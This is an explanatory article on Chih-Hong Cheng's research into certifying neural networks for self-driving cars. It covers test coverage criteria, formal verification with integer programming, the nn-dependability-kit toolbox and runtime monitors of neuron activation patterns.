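# Chih-Hong Cheng on the safety certification and assurance of neural networks

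## Why neural networks do not fit existing certification, and what Cheng proposed

Chih-Hong Cheng is a computer scientist who works on the safety of machines that contain neural networks, especially self-driving cars. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Since 2017, Cheng has worked with various co-authors on how such a program could pass certification, in which an assessor accepts, based on evidence required by a standard, that a system is safe enough to use. His background is in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically.

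Cheng earned a master's degree at National Taiwan University in 2008 and a doctorate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich in 2012, according to the University of Oldenburg's *Chih-Hong Cheng*. He then worked at the engineering group ABB, at fortiss (the Bavarian state research institute for software-intensive systems), at the car-parts maker DENSO and at the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, where he headed the department "Safety Assurance for AI". Automotive IQ's *Chih-Hong Cheng*, a speaker profile, also lists him as a sub-team lead for ISO PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles. In 2024 he moved to Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. He is now professor of Safety and Explainability of Learning Systems in Oldenburg and remains a visiting researcher at Chalmers. The proposals below date from his time at fortiss.

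### How ordinary software gets certified

Aircraft software has to satisfy a standard called DO-178C, and the electronics of road vehicles have to satisfy ISO 26262. Neither standard directly measures how safe a program is, because no such measure exists. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) acknowledge in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide to aviation testing, that no one has defined an objective test measure of software quality. Certification therefore relies on a disciplined process and the evidence it produces.

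In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, a two-page paper presented at the DATE conference in 2018, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) sort this evidence under three headings. First, the specification has to be valid, so engineers use prototypes, design reviews and acceptance tests to establish that they are building the right system. Second, the implementation has to be understandable, which in practice means that engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Third, the implementation has to be correct, which engineers show by testing until the tests meet a coverage rule.

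A trace can be as simple as a comment above a function that names the requirement the function serves, an example from Aravantinos and Diehl's *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Traces are useful for finding gaps. Code that engineers cannot trace to any requirement may do something nobody asked for, and a requirement with no corresponding code was probably forgotten.

Engineers use coverage rules to decide when to stop testing. They derive tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. The strictest rule in common use is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires for the most critical software and which NASA also lists for the highest risk class of ISO 26262. For example, if a branch depends on "A or B", two tests, one with only A true and one with both false, exercise both sides of it. But both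 tests would still pass if the programmer had left out B. MC/DC also requires a test with only B true, to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

### Where a network breaks the scheme

An engineer can easily trace a network's code, which is a short routine of multiplications and additions. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider practically impossible to map to particular functions. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the deeper problem is that DO-178C expects engineers to refine each requirement until someone can write code from it without further information. If engineers could do that for "recognise a pedestrian",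 they could write the program by hand instead of using a network.

Dmitriev and colleagues went through DO-178C objective by objective and found that a network could still meet all the objectives for Level D, the second-lowest of five criticality levels, provided that its weights stay frozen in operation. This is possible because the detailed requirements that a network cannot supply are not needed at Level D. Functions whose failure would be catastrophic are at the highest level.

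The specification is also a problem because only part of it, such as traffic rules, is still written down. The rest is implicit in the training examples, and reviewing a million images is very different from a usual design review.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the MC/DC test criterion becomes either trivial or nearly intractable, depending on the function each neuron applies to the weighted sum z of its inputs. Some networks use the smooth curve tan⁻¹(z). The same formula holds for every z, so the neurons contain no if-then-else, and a single test satisfies MC/DC for the whole network. Many others use ReLU, the function max(0, z), which puts an if-then-else in every neuron because it passes positive values and turns the rest into zero. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, which is about a million for 20 neurons and around 10⁷⁷ for a single layer of 256.

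This argument is right about tan⁻¹, but it conflates two rules when it turns to ReLU. MC/DC, as Hayhurst and colleagues define it, looks at one decision at a time, and the decision in a ReLU neuron has a single condition (is z positive?). One input that switches the neuron on and one that leaves it off are enough. A network therefore needs at most two tests per neuron, and far fewer in practice, because each input sets every neuron at once. The number of tests becomes exponential only under a much stronger rule, which requires every combination of neuron states. MC/DC is therefore too weak for ReLU networks as well, and only the stronger rule is infeasible. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage on a network.

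*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a criterion between these extremes, adapting MC/DC to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two test inputs cover a pair if the earlier neuron switches between on and off, no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron also switches. In the paper's toy network, changing the input from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1) takes one neuron from 0.4 to −1 and a neuron in the next layer from 0.8 to −14, while the other two neurons in the first one's layer keep their on-off state. Two layers of 100 neurons each contain 10,000 such pairs, which still requires a lot of testing but far less than covering all 2²⁰⁰ on-off combinations. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) kept structural coverage in its adapted version of ISO 26262, but required any test added to raise coverage to also meet the requirements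 on the data set.

These results do not establish whether covering a network's neurons in testing makes a car safe. Sun and colleagues judged their criteria by how many adversarial examples they helped find, meaning inputs that look alike to a person but get different answers from the network. In a 2018 paper discussed below, Cheng objected to simpler neuron-counting measures because a single neuron's activation usually has little to do with the network's final result.

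### The three adaptations of 2017

Cheng and colleagues kept the three headings and changed what goes under them.

For understandability, they replaced the trace from requirement to code with a trace from neuron to feature, meaning that engineers should be able to state what conditions activate an individual neuron. For correctness, they replaced MC/DC with formal analysis, a mathematical proof that the network obeys a stated safety property over a whole range of inputs. They also added data validation as a new kind of specification, which includes, for instance, checking that the examples used to train a driving function contain no risky driving.

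Their case study shows why the proof and the data check belong together. The network suggested highway manoeuvres from 84 input values, and it was required never to suggest a fast move to the left while another vehicle was there. The team first made sure that the training data contained no such manoeuvre. It then applied a proof method that Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess had developed in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017). The team had trained several networks on the same data, and was surprised to find that not all of them could guarantee the property.

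A formal proof covers only the rules that somebody has written down. The 2017 paper acknowledges this limit, promising "best effort" claims over a partly incomplete specification. Aviation researchers have since found a way to use partial proofs. In the hybrid design described in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a network replaces most of a large table of collision-avoidance advice, and the system keeps the original table entries for any region of inputs where the required property cannot be confirmed.

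The weakest of the three adaptations is the trace from neurons to features. Cheng and colleagues reported that techniques such as deconvolution, which works backwards from a neuron to the image patterns that excite it, made networks only partly understandable. A year later Frederik Diehl, a co-author of the 2017 paper, wrote with Aravantinos that interpreting the role of one particular neuron was acknowledged to be impossible, at least at the time. They proposed tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Each new version of a network would link to its predecessor and to the measured score that justified the change, and each training image would link to an entry in a detailed description of the operating environment. The SAFECOMP conference rejected their paper. One reviewer objected that traces from requirements to training data give no confidence that the trained network will meet those requirements,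 a gap that the neuron-level trace was supposed to close.

### From a proposal to a toolbox

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, implemented the proposal as open-source software. They arranged its functions in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of diagramming safety arguments, which link a safety goal to the evidence for it. A GSN diagram is a tree of goals, strategies for splitting a goal into smaller ones, assumptions, and, at the bottom, items of evidence called "solutions".

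The top goal is that the network functions correctly. The assumptions are that neither the software nor the hardware has a fault, which leaves those problems to the existing standards. The strategy is to argue correctness for each phase of the product's life.

| Phase | What engineers have to show | Evidence from the toolbox | What the evidence presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Labels are correct; data cover all operating scenarios | Projection coverage of combined conditions, with suggestions for new cases | Each item carries labels for weather, road type and so on |
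| Training and validation | The success rate is adequate, also per scenario; engineers understand the decisions | Interpretation precision, occlusion sensitivity | The network detects objects in images; someone has outlined the objects |
| Testing and generalisation | Performance survives disturbed inputs; the network obeys stated rules | Ordinary performance measures, perturbation loss, formal verification | Disturbances are known in advance; the rules fit into formulas |
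| Operation | A warning appears when past training does not support a decision | Runtime monitor of activation patterns | Similar situations produce similar patterns |

Much of the evidence consists of measurements that Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues had defined a few months earlier in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018). They wanted to quantify robustness against distorted or manipulated inputs, interpretability of what the network has learned, completeness of the data, and correctness of the answers.

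Two of the interpretability measurements start from the same heatmap. Engineers cover one small part of an image at a time and record the probability the network then assigns to the correct class. A position is "hot" if covering it pushes that probability below a chosen threshold, which means the network relied on what was there. In the paper's example, nine positions are hot and 30 overlap the pedestrian's body. Five of the hot positions are among those 30.

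- Interpretation precision is the share of hot positions that lie on the object, here 5/9, or about 56%. The other four lie in the surroundings, so the network partly recognises the pedestrian by what is nearby. A high value is good.
- Occlusion sensitivity is the share of the object's positions that are hot, here 5/30, or about 17%. All five are on the head. A low value is good, because it means that the network can probably still find a pedestrian who is partly hidden.

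Low precision calls for training images that show pedestrians in other surroundings, and high sensitivity calls for more images of half-hidden pedestrians. Both numbers depend on the threshold, though, and both can make a network look better than it is. A network with a single hot position, on the body, would have a perfect precision of 1/1 and a sensitivity of only 1/30. A network that no small patch can confuse has no hot positions, so its precision is 0/0, which is undefined.

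To measure robustness, engineers disturb each test image in several known ways, record the largest drop in the network's confidence, and average these drops over the test set. For one picture of a car, the worst disturbance lowered the probability of "car" from 0.91 to 0.69, a loss of 0.22. The toolbox paper applies this metric to German traffic signs. Random noise cut the network's confidence in an "end of no overtaking zone" sign from 100% to 16.6%. Across the whole data set, haze and fog did almost no harm, but snow did considerable harm.

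Test data cannot produce every on-off pattern of the neurons, so one of the completeness measures checks only whether they have produced all four on-off combinations for each pair of neurons in a chosen layer. For 256 neurons, there are 130,560 such combinations. For correctness, a weighted error score counts some mistakes more than others, with the most weight on mistaking a pedestrian for empty background.

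The metrics paper sets no pass mark for any of these numbers. It describes a "complete and validated set" of metrics as the ultimate goal, which had not yet been reached. An assessor shown a precision of 5/9 would have to decide alone whether it supports the goal above it in the diagram. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg also say in a footnote that the diagram may be incomplete, but it must be complete to support the conclusion that a network functions correctly if the four phases are handled well.

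### The toolbox in use

*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest public account of the toolbox in use. It describes two projects, one that looked for diabetic eye disease in retinal images and one that detected pedestrians and stopped vehicles in road tunnels. Some of the authors worked at fortiss and the rest at the two companies involved, so this is not an independent trial.

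The teams did get practical help. In the medical project, the neuron measurements suggested that many neurons were superfluous. The developers pruned the network by 74%, which more than halved its prediction time and slightly reduced its accuracy. In the tunnel project, the disturbance test showed that noise reduced confidence by 95% on average, and the developers retrained with noisy images.

The projects are much less encouraging as a trial of the safety argument. Neither team worked from the GSN diagram; they chose measurements through discussion. Both skipped scenario coverage, one because it lacked labels and the other because a tunnel hardly varies. Both also skipped formal verification, because they understood the network's features too poorly to write down properties worth proving. The unsolved problem of neuron-to-feature understanding therefore prevented the second adaptation too.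 The toolbox was useful to developers as a diagnostic tool, but no assessor had to accept anything based on its results.

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report that it was used to improve a level-3 component that Audi developed for highway manoeuvres. At level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions while the driver stands ready to take over. This is the most prominent application and the hardest to examine, because the engineers used a proprietary version and readers cannot tell from the public code what they ran.

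That public code appears dormant. In May 2024, *dependable-ai / nn-dependability-kit*, its entry in the Ecosyste.ms index of open-source projects, listed 25 open issues and a last code change more than a year old. The index had last refreshed its data about a year earlier, so there may have been later work that it did not show. In the project's README, the developers caution that the two free solvers behind the proof engine may both crash on the same problem, and they strongly advise industrial users to use IBM's commercial solver CPLEX instead.

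## Evidence before deployment: test coverage and formal proof

The developers in both industrial projects skipped scenario coverage and formal verification, the two parts of the toolbox with the most theory behind them. Engineers use scenario coverage to find driving conditions missing from their data, and formal verification to rule out errors on untested inputs.

### Counting pairs of driving conditions

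In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) saw testing as the most plausible route to certification, because proofs did not scale and there was often no specification to prove. Their tests aimed to cover driving conditions rather than neurons, since engineers cannot dictate what an individual neuron means. ISO 26262 already recommends dividing a program's inputs into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that the program should treat alike, but even a few conditions produce a great many classes.

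In the toolbox paper, Cheng and colleagues use five conditions: weather (cloudy, rainy, sunny), time (day, night), lane (inner, outer), curvature (straight, left, right) and road surface (dry, wet). These give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 classes. Six photos of the A9 motorway near Munich, each from a different class, cover 8.3% of the classes (6/72). A realistic list might have 40 conditions, which would give at least 2⁴⁰ classes, or about a trillion.

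k-projection coverage asks for less. Engineers pick a small number k, and the data must contain every combination of values for any k of the conditions. With k = 2, the combinations to cover are pairs:

- weather with each of the other four conditions: 6 + 6 + 9 + 6 = 27
- time with lane, curvature and surface: 4 + 6 + 4 = 14
- lane with curvature and surface: 6 + 4 = 10
- curvature with surface: 6

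That makes 57 pairs. Each photo contains ten of them, but the six photos overlap and cover only 32/57, or 56%. The toolbox's solver then proposes a seventh photo, showing a cloudy night on a dry right-hand bend in the inner lane. Seven of its ten pairs are new, so coverage rises by 7/57 to 39/57. Full coverage takes at least nine photos, because each shows only one of the nine combinations of weather and curvature, but that is far fewer than 72.

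The general definition also lets experts ask for more data on important conditions:

coverage = Σ min(n(c), w(c)) / Σ w(c)

Both sums run over every possible combination c of values for any k conditions. n(c) is the number of data points that contain the combination, and w(c) is the number required. w(c) is normally the product of the weights that experts give to the individual values. If rain has weight 3 and night has weight 2, the data need six images of rainy nights. Engineers can exclude impossible combinations, such as sunshine at night.

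Cheng and colleagues proved that the number of data points needed to cover every class grows exponentially with the number of conditions, whereas a polynomial number is enough to cover every combination of values among any k conditions, for a fixed k. Twenty conditions with three values each produce 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 classes but only 190 × 9 = 1,710 pairs of values and 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 triples. The paper incorrectly gives the number of triples as 10,260.

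For k = 3, finding the single scenario that adds the most coverage is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle that involves assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list of three-part clauses is true. For each clause, the existing data contain a scenario with the three values that would make it false. A new scenario can add a new triple for every three conditions only if it avoids all these combinations, in which case it also solves the puzzle.

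The team therefore used an integer-programming solver for the search, which maximises a sum subject to linear inequalities. Each value of each condition gets a variable that is 1 if the new scenario has that value and 0 otherwise. Each missing pair gets a variable p, with the constraint 0 ≤ u + v − 2p ≤ 1, where u and v are the variables for the pair's two values. This makes p equal 1 if u and v are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises the number of newly covered pairs. It chooses one scenario at a time, so the finished set may be larger than necessary. In a trial with six conditions in the driving simulator CARLA, the team started from five images and needed six more to cover all 69 possible pairs.

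### Scenes in one class may not behave alike

Test coverage helps find gaps, but using it as safety evidence assumes that one image can represent its whole class. In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) treat this assumption as an expert's belief, which new tests can overturn. For instance, experts may believe that a network will detect the vehicle ahead in any daytime image, until a test shows that it misses a white truck in heavy snow.

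A "believed equivalence" holds if any two tests in the same class get the same evaluation, such as "detection correct". When a new test gets a different evaluation from the others in its class, engineers either repair the network or refine the classes. They can refine the classes by splitting a value, for example vehicles into white and other colours, or by adding a condition such as snow.

Refinement lowers coverage, but not by much. Suppose the data cover all 57 pairs in the motorway example and engineers split "wet" into "wet" and "snow-covered". The new value forms ten pairs with the values of the other conditions, and the photo that caused the split covers four of them. Coverage drops to 61/67, and two more well-chosen photos make it complete again. In general, the number of extra tests needed after a split grows more slowly with the number of conditions than the number needed for the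 original coverage.

However, the definition requires agreement but not correctness, so a class in which the network misses every vehicle satisfies it. Cheng and Yan's experiments also suggest that agreement can be easy to achieve. They tested a lane-keeping network with six numerical inputs, and their tool cut the input ranges into intervals whenever two tests in a class disagreed. After 80,000 tests, the six ranges had 41, 22, 18, 15, 16 and 3 intervals, and new cuts had become rare. But those intervals produce about 11.7 million classes, and 80,000 tests can reach fewer than 1% of them, so most classes agree only because they are empty. The cuts also depended heavily on the order in which the tool considered the inputs.

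*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), a paper on an open-source testing tool of the same name, gives a better idea of how much behaviour can vary within a class. It applies pair coverage to the planning and control software of Apollo 6, Baidu's self-driving system, in a simulator. The tool generated 15 abstract scenarios and turned each into three concrete ones. It then varied these by adding vehicles timed to meet the car at a chosen point, such as where it crosses into another lane. If the car reaches that point after t seconds and the new vehicle drives at speed v, the vehicle starts about v × t metres from the point. The number of vehicles stays within the range the abstract scenario allows, so the class does not change.

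Of the 45 original scenarios, 5 led to a collision or a near miss, compared with 130 of the 273 variations. The variations were designed to cause trouble, so 130/273 is not an accident rate, but a tester who had stopped at one scene per class would have missed most of these collisions and near misses. Tests with ComOpT also showed that Apollo sometimes could not make a simple right turn because it had not changed lanes first. ComOpT won the 2021 IEEE AI Autonomous Vehicle Testing Challenge against more than 110 teams.

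None of this gives an assessor a failure rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, which Cheng co-wrote, concede that the remaining risk is unknown even after 100% coverage. They propose to estimate the probability θ that the car fails in a randomly chosen scenario from its real operation:

θ = Σ θᵢ × Opᵢ

Coverage measures neither θᵢ, the probability of failure within class i, nor Opᵢ, the share of real driving in that class.

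The same paper compares testing class by class with simply driving many miles, and neither always wins. Suppose that one fault causes a failure in 0.1% of scenarios, and engineers have 1,000 tests and repair the fault if they find it. Random driving leaves an expected failure probability of 0.001 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00037. Now suppose that the engineers run ten tests in each of 100 classes and the fault affects only one class:

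- If that class makes up 0.2% of driving, half of its scenarios fail. Ten tests almost certainly find the fault, and the expected failure probability falls to about 0.000001.
- If it makes up 20% of driving, only 0.5% of its scenarios fail. Ten tests will probably miss the fault, and 0.00095 remains, which is worse than with random driving.

(One sentence in the paper has the result for common classes the wrong way round, but its formulas agree with this example.)

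Most class-by-class testing happens in simulators, which adds another uncertainty. In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues compare 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) with 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points. The simulator reaches only 83% and fails, but an improved version with 58 near misses passes. They acknowledge that the comparison would be much harder with crashes, because a small road sample would usually contain none. The 2025 paper is therefore a plan for obtaining a failure rate, and the hardest inputs, such as the true distribution of driving scenarios, are still missing.

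### Turning a neuron into inequalities

A proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every input in a range. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng and colleagues translate the whole network into linear equations and inequalities and pass them to a solver.

The weighted sum z that enters a neuron is linear, but the ReLU output x = max(0, z) bends at zero. The encoding therefore adds a variable b, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and a constant M at least as large as the absolute value of z can be. Six inequalities then force x to equal max(0, z).

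If a neuron computes z = 3p − 2q from inputs p and q between 0 and 1, then z lies between −2 and 3, so M = 3 is large enough.

| Inequality | If z = 2 | If z = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0 |
| x ≥ z | x ≥ 2 | x ≥ −1 |
| z − bM ≤ 0 | b must be 1 | holds for either b |
| z + (1 − b)M ≥ 0 | holds for either b | b must be 0 |
| x ≤ z + (1 − b)M | x ≤ 2 | x ≤ 2 |
| x ≤ bM | x ≤ 3 | x ≤ 0 |
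| Result | x = 2 | x = 0 |

To prove a rule, engineers add its violation as another constraint. Any solution the solver finds is then an input that breaks the rule, so if the solver establishes that no solution exists, no input in the range can break it.

Any M above 3 would also be correct here, but a large M makes the search much slower. Solvers first let b take fractional values, which gives an easy problem and a rough bound, and then split into the cases b = 0 and b = 1 where the bound is too loose. With z = −1 and M = 3, a fractional b allows x to reach 1, although the true output is 0. With M = 10,000, x can reach 4,999.5, so the bound is useless and the solver has to split far more often.

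Cheng and colleagues find a small M by passing the ranges of the inputs through the network layer by layer, as with p and q above. A neuron whose z is always positive or always negative needs no b. The ranges grow too wide in deeper layers because the calculation ignores how neurons depend on each other. To tighten them, the team also solves small optimisation problems over neighbouring layers. On one network with 200 hidden neurons that recognised handwritten digits, the tighter ranges and a better splitting order allowed a check that had timed out after an hour to finish in 65.5 seconds. Some easy checks became slower, including one that went from 0.3 to 18.7 seconds.

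### Maximum resilience

The same encoding can measure how much disturbance a classifier tolerates. For a class m, the maximum resilience Φₘ is the smallest total change to an input that can push m out of the network's k most probable classes:

Φₘ = min Σ|εᵢ|, over all inputs a and disturbances ε such that

- pₘ(a) ≥ α × pⱼ(a) for every other class j, and
- pⱼ(a + ε) ≥ pₘ(a + ε) for at least k other classes j.

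The network assigns probability pⱼ to class j. The factor α excludes inputs for which no class was clearly most probable to begin with, since a tiny disturbance would change their classification. The minimum is taken over all allowed inputs, so Φₘ describes the network and not just one test image. Cheng and colleagues suggest using Φₘ as a contract in which the sensor designers guarantee that the total error stays below it.

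With k = 2, the value in their experiments, this contract guarantees only that, below Φₘ, the correct class stays among the top two. It may still drop to second place, and then the network gives the wrong answer.

For a game-playing network with 27 inputs and 15 hidden neurons, Φₘ was 0.15 at α = 1.1 and 1.27 at α = 1.7. Analyzing a network for a simulated highway game, with 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons, took 2,247 seconds with 360-fold parallel computing. The paper acknowledges that α sometimes had to be set high for the analysis to finish, which limits the guarantee to inputs about which the network is very confident. For the digit images, it reports only checks around single inputs.

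### The highway predictor

The highway case study shows more directly what a proof can add to testing. The network's 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles around it and the road, and its output is a probability distribution over sideways speed and forward acceleration. Cheng and colleagues used the solver to search for the highest mean sideways speed to the left that the network could output with a vehicle on the car's left.

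| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Highest sideways speed (m/s) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5.4 |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 549.1 |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28.2 |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 645.9 |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 13,351.2 |
| 4 × 60 | not found before the time limit | – |
| 4 × 60 | proved never above 3 | 11,059.8 |

Although all these networks learned from the same data, their worst cases differ by a factor of more than four, so engineers have to repeat the proof for each trained network. The paper does not give the limit that the networks had to meet. If it were 1 m/s, for instance, only the two smallest networks would pass.

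For the largest network, the solver could not find the exact maximum but could prove a bound of 3 m/s in about three hours. Proving a bound is often easier because the solver can discard any case that cannot exceed it. The proof does not show that moving at 3 m/s towards an occupied lane is safe. It also covers only the mean of the distribution, so the network may still assign some probability to faster moves.

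### Scale and specification

A network of 4 × 60 neurons is tiny, and verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. Their developers compare them every year at VNN-COMP, a competition with standard networks, properties and hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The tool α,β-CROWN won that year and again in 2026. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits a problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. For smaller networks it still uses a mixed-integer encoding, as Cheng's team did.

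The 2026 competition problems included image classifiers far larger than the highway predictor, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. They also describe a gap between the proof and the running program, because many tools reason about exact real numbers while a computer rounds at every step. An input very close to the limit can therefore pass or fail depending on the software that runs the network. The organisers tightened their rules for checking counterexamples in 2026 but could not remove this dependence on software.

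Engineers must also write the rule to be proved, however fast the tools are. This is easy when a network's inputs and outputs have plain meanings. In another example from the toolbox paper, a network selects which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow from a list with ten slots. If only eight vehicles are present, it must never select slot 9 or 10. Engineers can write this rule as a few linear constraints, and the toolbox searches for an input that violates it. But a network that satisfies the rule could still select the wrong vehicle from the first eight slots.

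There is no known formula for expressing even "there is a pedestrian ahead" in terms of pixels, so most proofs about image networks concern robustness, meaning that small changes to a given picture do not change the answer. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification language introduced at the 2026 competition, allows more kinds of rules, including rules about several networks at once, but a person still has to write them. Cheng's later attempts to prove more about camera-based networks rely on an assumption, which a monitor has to check while the car is driving.

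## Checking a network's decisions while it runs

A car cannot directly check whether its own perception is right. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, explain that monitors for ordinary software can usually read the facts they need from the system's state. A perception monitor would need to check whether a pedestrian is really there, but the car relies on the network to find that out. The monitor therefore has to look for indirect signs of error, either by comparing the network's output with another sensor, the laws of physics or earlier frames, or by examining the neurons that produced the output.

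A network's own confidence is a poor sign of whether its decision is reliable. In one experiment, a network trained only on handwritten digits assigned about 4,000 of 10,000 pictures of clothing to some digit with a probability of at least 0.95.

### Recording activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, look at a layer close to the output, where neurons tend to represent high-level features. The activation pattern of an image lists which neurons in that layer are on (1) and which are off (0). Engineers build and use the monitor in four steps:

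1. After training, they run the training images through the network again and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. They record the activation pattern of each of these images, in a separate set for each class.
3. They enlarge each set with every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ positions. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance.
4. In operation, the monitor looks up each new image's pattern in the set for the class the network has chosen, and warns if the pattern is missing.

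Suppose the layer has three neurons and the only recorded pattern is 001. To enlarge the set by one step, the algorithm frees one position at a time, so that it can be either 0 or 1. Freeing the first position adds 101, freeing the second adds 011, and freeing the third adds 000. With γ = 1 the monitor therefore accepts 001, 101, 011 and 000. With γ = 2 it accepts everything except 110, and with γ = 3 it accepts every pattern and can never warn.

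The monitor stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one bit at a time and merges branches that continue in the same way. For the four patterns above, the diagram needs only the first two bits to accept 00 or reject 11. The branches for 01 and 10 both lead to the same test of whether the third bit is 1. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, no matter how many patterns the set contains. But the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in wider layers the engineers monitor only the neurons that most influence the chosen class.

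The choice of γ is a compromise. The team increased it step by step on a validation set, looking for a value at which a warning often coincides with an error. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by monitoring a 40-neuron layer in a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images.

| γ | Images with a warning | Warnings that are real errors | Errors that get a warning |
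|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

The paper does not give the last column, but it follows from the others. The network makes 119 errors on 10,000 images. With γ = 0, the monitor warns 766 times and catches 82 of them. With γ = 2, it warns 60 times and catches 19. The paper correctly describes the γ = 2 monitor as largely silent but informative when it warns. However, the monitor misses the other 100 errors, so the error rate among the accepted images is still 1.0%, only slightly below the 1.2% without a monitor.

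The results on German traffic signs look better. The team monitored only the stop-sign class, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut warnings from 32.92% to 4.58% of images and raised the share that were real errors from 10.13% to 54.54%. These figures imply that the monitor at γ = 3 still caught three quarters of the errors it caught at γ = 0, with 86% fewer warnings. But the sample may have been very small. All eight reported percentages fit a set of 240 images, in which case 54.54% would be 6 errors in 11 warnings. The paper gives no error rate for stop signs alone, so the share of all stop-sign errors caught is unknown.

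### What a warning proves

Cheng and colleagues argue that their monitor should be easier to certify than a statistical one because it gives a "sure guarantee". The monitor stores every pattern from the correctly classified training images, so any pattern it reports as unseen did not occur in those images. This remains true in any driving conditions, whereas a probability estimated on test data may not.

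An assessor wants to know whether the network's decisions are correct, but the guarantee covers only patterns. At γ = 2, more than two thirds of the MNIST warnings concerned digits that the network had classified correctly. A warning also does not prove that the image is unlike the training data. A tiny change in brightness can switch several neurons whose values are close to zero, and a training image that the network misclassified may itself trigger a warning because the monitor never stored its pattern.

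The absence of a warning proves even less, because very different images can switch on the same neurons, and the enlarged set includes patterns that no training image produced. The figure that would matter most to an assessor, the 31.66% chance that a warning signals an error, is an ordinary statistic. According to a footnote in the paper, it carries over to operation only if the data there resemble the validation data. The figure may therefore be wrong when the data differ, which is the situation the monitor is meant to detect.

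Cheng (2020) strengthened the guarantee in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* after trying such monitors on a small race track. Slight changes in light during the day caused false alarms at rates of up to about 1%, which he considered unacceptable for driving.

His solution is to store, for each training image, every pattern that a small disturbance of that image could produce. The algorithm assumes that each input value may shift by up to Δ and calculates a range for each neuron, much as the proof method of 2017 does. It records a 1 if the whole range is above zero and a 0 if no part of it is. A range that is only partly above zero, such as −0.1 to 0.2, gets a "don't care", written "–", which allows both. Ranges of 0.2 to 0.5, −0.3 to −0.1 and −0.1 to 0.2 give the pattern 10–, so the monitor stores 100 and 101. The Hamming method would allow any one of the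 three neurons to switch, including the two that no small disturbance can switch.

A warning from this monitor proves that the input differs from every training input by more than Δ in at least one value. This is a statement about the input itself, which the 2018 monitor could not provide. (Engineers can also apply Δ to the features in an intermediate layer, and the statement is then about those features.)

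On the race track, the best ordinary monitor gave false alarms on 0.62% of inputs, and the robust version on 0.125%. The robust version detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary one. If the network processes ten images per second and false alarms are spread evenly, there is one every 80 seconds instead of every 16, which is still far too many if each one makes the car brake. Cheng also found that some monitors without any false alarms hardly ever gave warnings, which is consistent with his theorem because it limits false alarms near the training data but doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects anything.

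### A box around the training data

On-off patterns ignore how strongly a neuron responds. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead record each neuron's smallest and largest values, which also works for neurons other than ReLU. In their example with two neurons, the training inputs of one class produce values from 0 to 0.04 in one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the other. These ranges form a rectangle, or a higher-dimensional box if there are more neurons. The monitor accepts (0.03, 0.35) and rejects (0.2, 0.35), although both have the on-off pattern 11.

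A single box can contain large empty regions if the training data form separate groups, so Henzinger and colleagues first sort the values into clusters and draw a box around each. They criticised the 2018 monitor because its decision diagrams scale only to layers with a few neurons. Boxes need just two numbers per neuron. (According to Cheng and colleagues, another team later avoided the problem by storing the on-off patterns as plain arrays and comparing them on a graphics processor.)

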